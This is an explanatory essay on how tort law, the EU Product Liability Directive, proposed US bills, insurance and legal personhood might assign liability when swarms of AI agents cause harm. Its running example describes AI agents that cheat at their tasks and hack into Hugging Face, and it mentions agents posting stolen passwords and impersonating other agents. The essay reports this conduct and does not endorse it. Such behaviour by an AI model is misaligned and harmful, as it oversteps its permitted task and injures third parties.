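The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. The leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A company that spends heavily on investigating a break-in could face the same objection. The anti-hacking law avoids this objection by covering the cost of checking what an intruder changed, but it requires the plaintiff to prove knowledge.

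### Product liability

In most US states a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful it was. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app, which her son had used before his suicide. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would classify the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

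The European Union has already settled it. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. Several of its rules suit swarms:

- A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider how it can be expected to interact with other products. An agent that is safe alone could therefore be defective because of what it does in a group.
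- A company's liability doesn't shrink because someone else's conduct also contributed to the harm.
- If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the victim may only have to show that one is likely. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim. The directive, like most American product liability law, also covers only products that a company has supplied to somebody, and OpenAI never released HPIM, the main model in the attack. These rules work better for agents that customers run than for accidents inside a lab.

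### Liability for those who act for a company

An employer has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them well. American agency law treats AI agents only as instruments, so this rule doesn't directly cover them. The result is often the same, though, because a company is responsible for how it uses its instruments.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and legal defences, describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it was not responsible because the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, including fees.

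Unlike the chatbot, which was doing its job, OpenAI's agents were cheating on theirs. An older case, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), suggests how a court might deal with that if it treated AI agents like employees. A drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned wheels that flooded the dry dock where the ship was resting. The government had to pay for the damage, although nobody had told him to touch the wheels and he gained nothing by it. The court reasoned that keeping a crew near a dock creates a risk of this kind of damage. A company that runs thousands of agents trained to hack creates a risk of break-ins in much the same way.

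*Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946) is useful when one company builds an agent and another uses it. A harbour authority in Liverpool hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone. The hirer told the driver which cargo to move, but the harbour authority decided how he worked the crane, so the House of Lords held the authority responsible. A developer that trains an agent's habits resembles the harbour authority, and a customer that sets its tasks resembles the hirer.

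This kind of liability does depend on the agents' conduct, because an employer is liable only for a wrong that an employee committed. If the wrong requires intent, the plaintiff has to show that an agent had it. But if every agent that could have committed the wrong belonged to the same company, the plaintiff doesn't have to identify which one did.

### Several contributors to one harm

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) has an example with the same structure as the case of Ash, Birch and Cedar, whose simultaneous downloads crash a hospital's server. Three people independently lean on a parked car and push it over the edge of a mountain, though any two of them would have been enough. Under the Restatement, each person is a cause of the car's destruction. Similarly, if three clinics each carelessly let an agent make bulk downloads, each clinic could be liable,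 and none could excuse itself by pointing to the other two.

Courts can also relax the rules of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one shot hit their companion in the eye. Nobody could tell who had fired it, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he hadn't. The same approach could help when agents from two companies post under one another's names. It depends on both defendants having been careless, so it wouldn't help against a company that had run its agents responsibly.

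Once several parties are liable, someone has to divide the bill. Suppose an online travel agency runs 200 agents built on another company's model. The agents share work through a third company's message platform, and their combined requests knock out a ticket seller's website for a weekend. None of them intended this. The ticket seller loses $10 million, and a jury divides the fault as follows (all figures are invented):

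- 45% to the developer, which had trained the model to keep trying and never tested it in groups
- 25% to the travel agency, the deployer, which left the agents running with nobody watching
- 20% to the platform, which ignored complaints about the traffic
- 10% to the ticket seller, which had put off limiting automated requests

The ticket seller bears its own 10%, which leaves $9 million. The deployer owes $2.5 million of this but has only $500,000, so the result depends on who covers the missing $2 million.

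| | Each pays only its own share | Each is liable for the whole | Only the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $4.5 million | $5.9 million | $9 million |
| Deployer pays | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0 |
| Platform pays | $2 million | $2.6 million | $0 |
| Ticket seller receives | $7 million | $9 million | $9 million |

In the second column, the developer and the platform split the missing $2 million in proportion to their fault, 45 to 20. So the developer pays about $1.4 million extra ($2 million × 45/65). California uses a rule like this for financial losses, but for pain and suffering each defendant pays only its own share.

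The last column is based on another model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, exempt deployers, and void contracts that pass the cost on to others. The bill wouldn't apply to a loss this small. Its approach gives victims one clear party to sue but gives deployers less reason to watch their agents.

If the developer is abroad or bankrupt, the deployer may have to take its place. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that this would happen under the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, and that the deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. If each party otherwise pays only its own share, the travel agency would owe $7 million but has only $500,000. The ticket seller would receive $2.5 million, including $2 million from the platform.

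### The bar on blaming the AI

In all these cases, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this section to answer the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking.

The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis found no case in which such a defence had succeeded, so the law was preventive. Technology companies and the state's Chamber of Commerce feared that a broad reading would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text addresses this concern by allowing evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

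Under these exceptions, OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, though it can't argue that its agents acted on their own. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, such as the knowledge that the anti-hacking law requires. The section applies when the AI harmed "the plaintiff", which fits a hacked company better than a nonprofit that spent time on briefings.

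The section may be even weaker in a mixed swarm. It stops a company from blaming the AI it developed, modified or used, but apparently not from blaming another company's AI. If agents from five companies joined an attack, each company could argue that the other four companies' agents caused the damage. The plaintiff would then need the rules for harm with several contributors.

### Proposals to widen or narrow liability

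Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in the law, especially for model developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, addresses one of these gaps. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

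That rule would suit the Hugging Face case, where the harmed company was neither a customer nor a user. If "liable" means liable without fault, Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove what any agent intended or that OpenAI had been careless. In a swarm, though, many agents never interact with the victim directly. If one developer's agent only posts a stolen password and another developer's agent uses it, a court would have to decide whether posting the password was an action against the victim.

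Other proposals leave more to the existing rules. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). By contrast, the Illinois bill *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would exempt a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Plaintiffs would again have to prove a state of mind, though a human one rather than the swarm's.

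### Making the swarm itself pay

All these rules place liability on a person or company behind the agents. If a swarm can be a group agent, as Christian List's theory allows, the law could in principle hold the swarm itself liable. List told Franklin and Rachman that this can fill a responsibility gap, as it does with companies. Even if no employee or director is individually liable, the company can be, and it can pay compensation. But he acknowledged that a court can take a company's assets, whereas an AI system may have none.

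In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that legal personality for AI wasn't necessary. Argentina's government has since considered giving legal status to companies run by AI.

A company of that kind could have a registered name and a bank account, so a victim would know whom to sue. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to register, so a law about AI-run companies would not have covered them. They also had nobody who could answer to a court on behalf of the whole group.

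Under maritime law, something can be held liable for harm without being a person or having a mind. If a ship damages a pier, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the pier's owner, whether or not the ship's owner was careless. A court could do the same with a digital wallet that a swarm controlled. But seizure compensates the victim only if the thing seized has value, and most swarms have no wallet.

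#### Insurance

The law could instead require operators to insure their agents, as it requires drivers to insure their cars. But copies of one model tend to fail together, which makes them harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year (invented figures). It expects $10 million in claims. If the operators' accidents are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the insurer will rarely face more than 20. If all the operators use the same model and one flaw sets off every claim, the expected total is still $10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the insurer will owe $1 billion.

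The United States deals with a similar problem in nuclear power. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool. AI developers could do the same, which would also give them a reason to monitor one another's agents.

#### Identities and records that outlast the agents

A judgment against a swarm is useless if the swarm no longer exists, and the runs in the Hugging Face attack ended within days. Some of those agents signed messages with digital keys, which help to show that two messages came from the same source, but not which company should pay for what that source did.

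To help a court, an identity would have to work more like a car's number plate. The operator would register each run before it started and keep the logs where the agents couldn't alter them, and other agents couldn't use that run's identity. The records, and any money set aside for victims, would have to be kept until victims can no longer sue. Delaware allows lawsuits against a company for three years after it dissolves, and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would give victims six years from when they discover the harm.

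### The objection that the swarm would become a shield

If a swarm could be held legally responsible, companies could use it to escape liability. Air Canada made a small attempt at this with its argument about its chatbot. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis quotes legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against any development that lets those who profited from creating AI avoid liability for its consequences.

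US maritime law can limit a shipowner's liability to what the ship is worth after the voyage. When the *Titanic* sank, only the lifeboats and some income from the voyage remained, worth about $92,000, against claims of about $16 million. In 1914 the Supreme Court allowed the owner to ask for the limit, and the claimants eventually settled for about $664,000. A developer could similarly limit its liability by putting its riskiest agents into a separate legal person with almost no money.

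Defenders of personhood can reply that corporate law has long faced this problem. A company's debts are normally its own, but people who work for it remain liable for wrongs they commit themselves. Courts can also hold the people behind a company liable if it was only a shell. *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961) concerned a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets. The California Supreme Court held that someone who ran such a company could be personally liable for its debts, but that the director in this case must first get a chance to contest the claim.

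The reply is only partly convincing, because courts don't always step in. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. When a cab injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held that dividing the business and underinsuring it wasn't enough to make the owner personally liable. A developer could divide its agents in the same way far more cheaply, so a low insurance requirement might limit what victims could recover.

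Legal personhood for a swarm would do less harm if the developer and operator also remained liable, so that a victim could collect from them whatever the swarm couldn't pay. But personhood adds little when a solvent company is behind the agents, since the victim could have sued the company anyway. OpenAI, for example, has the money to compensate Hugging Face.

Legal personhood would be most useful where nobody can find the operator, or where several operators were all careful and the harm happened anyway. Even there, a fund could compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person. The United States taxes each dose of certain vaccines a small amount to fund payments to people injured by them, who don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A similar charge on running AI agents could fund compensation for a swarm's victims, whether or not anyone works out what the swarm intended.
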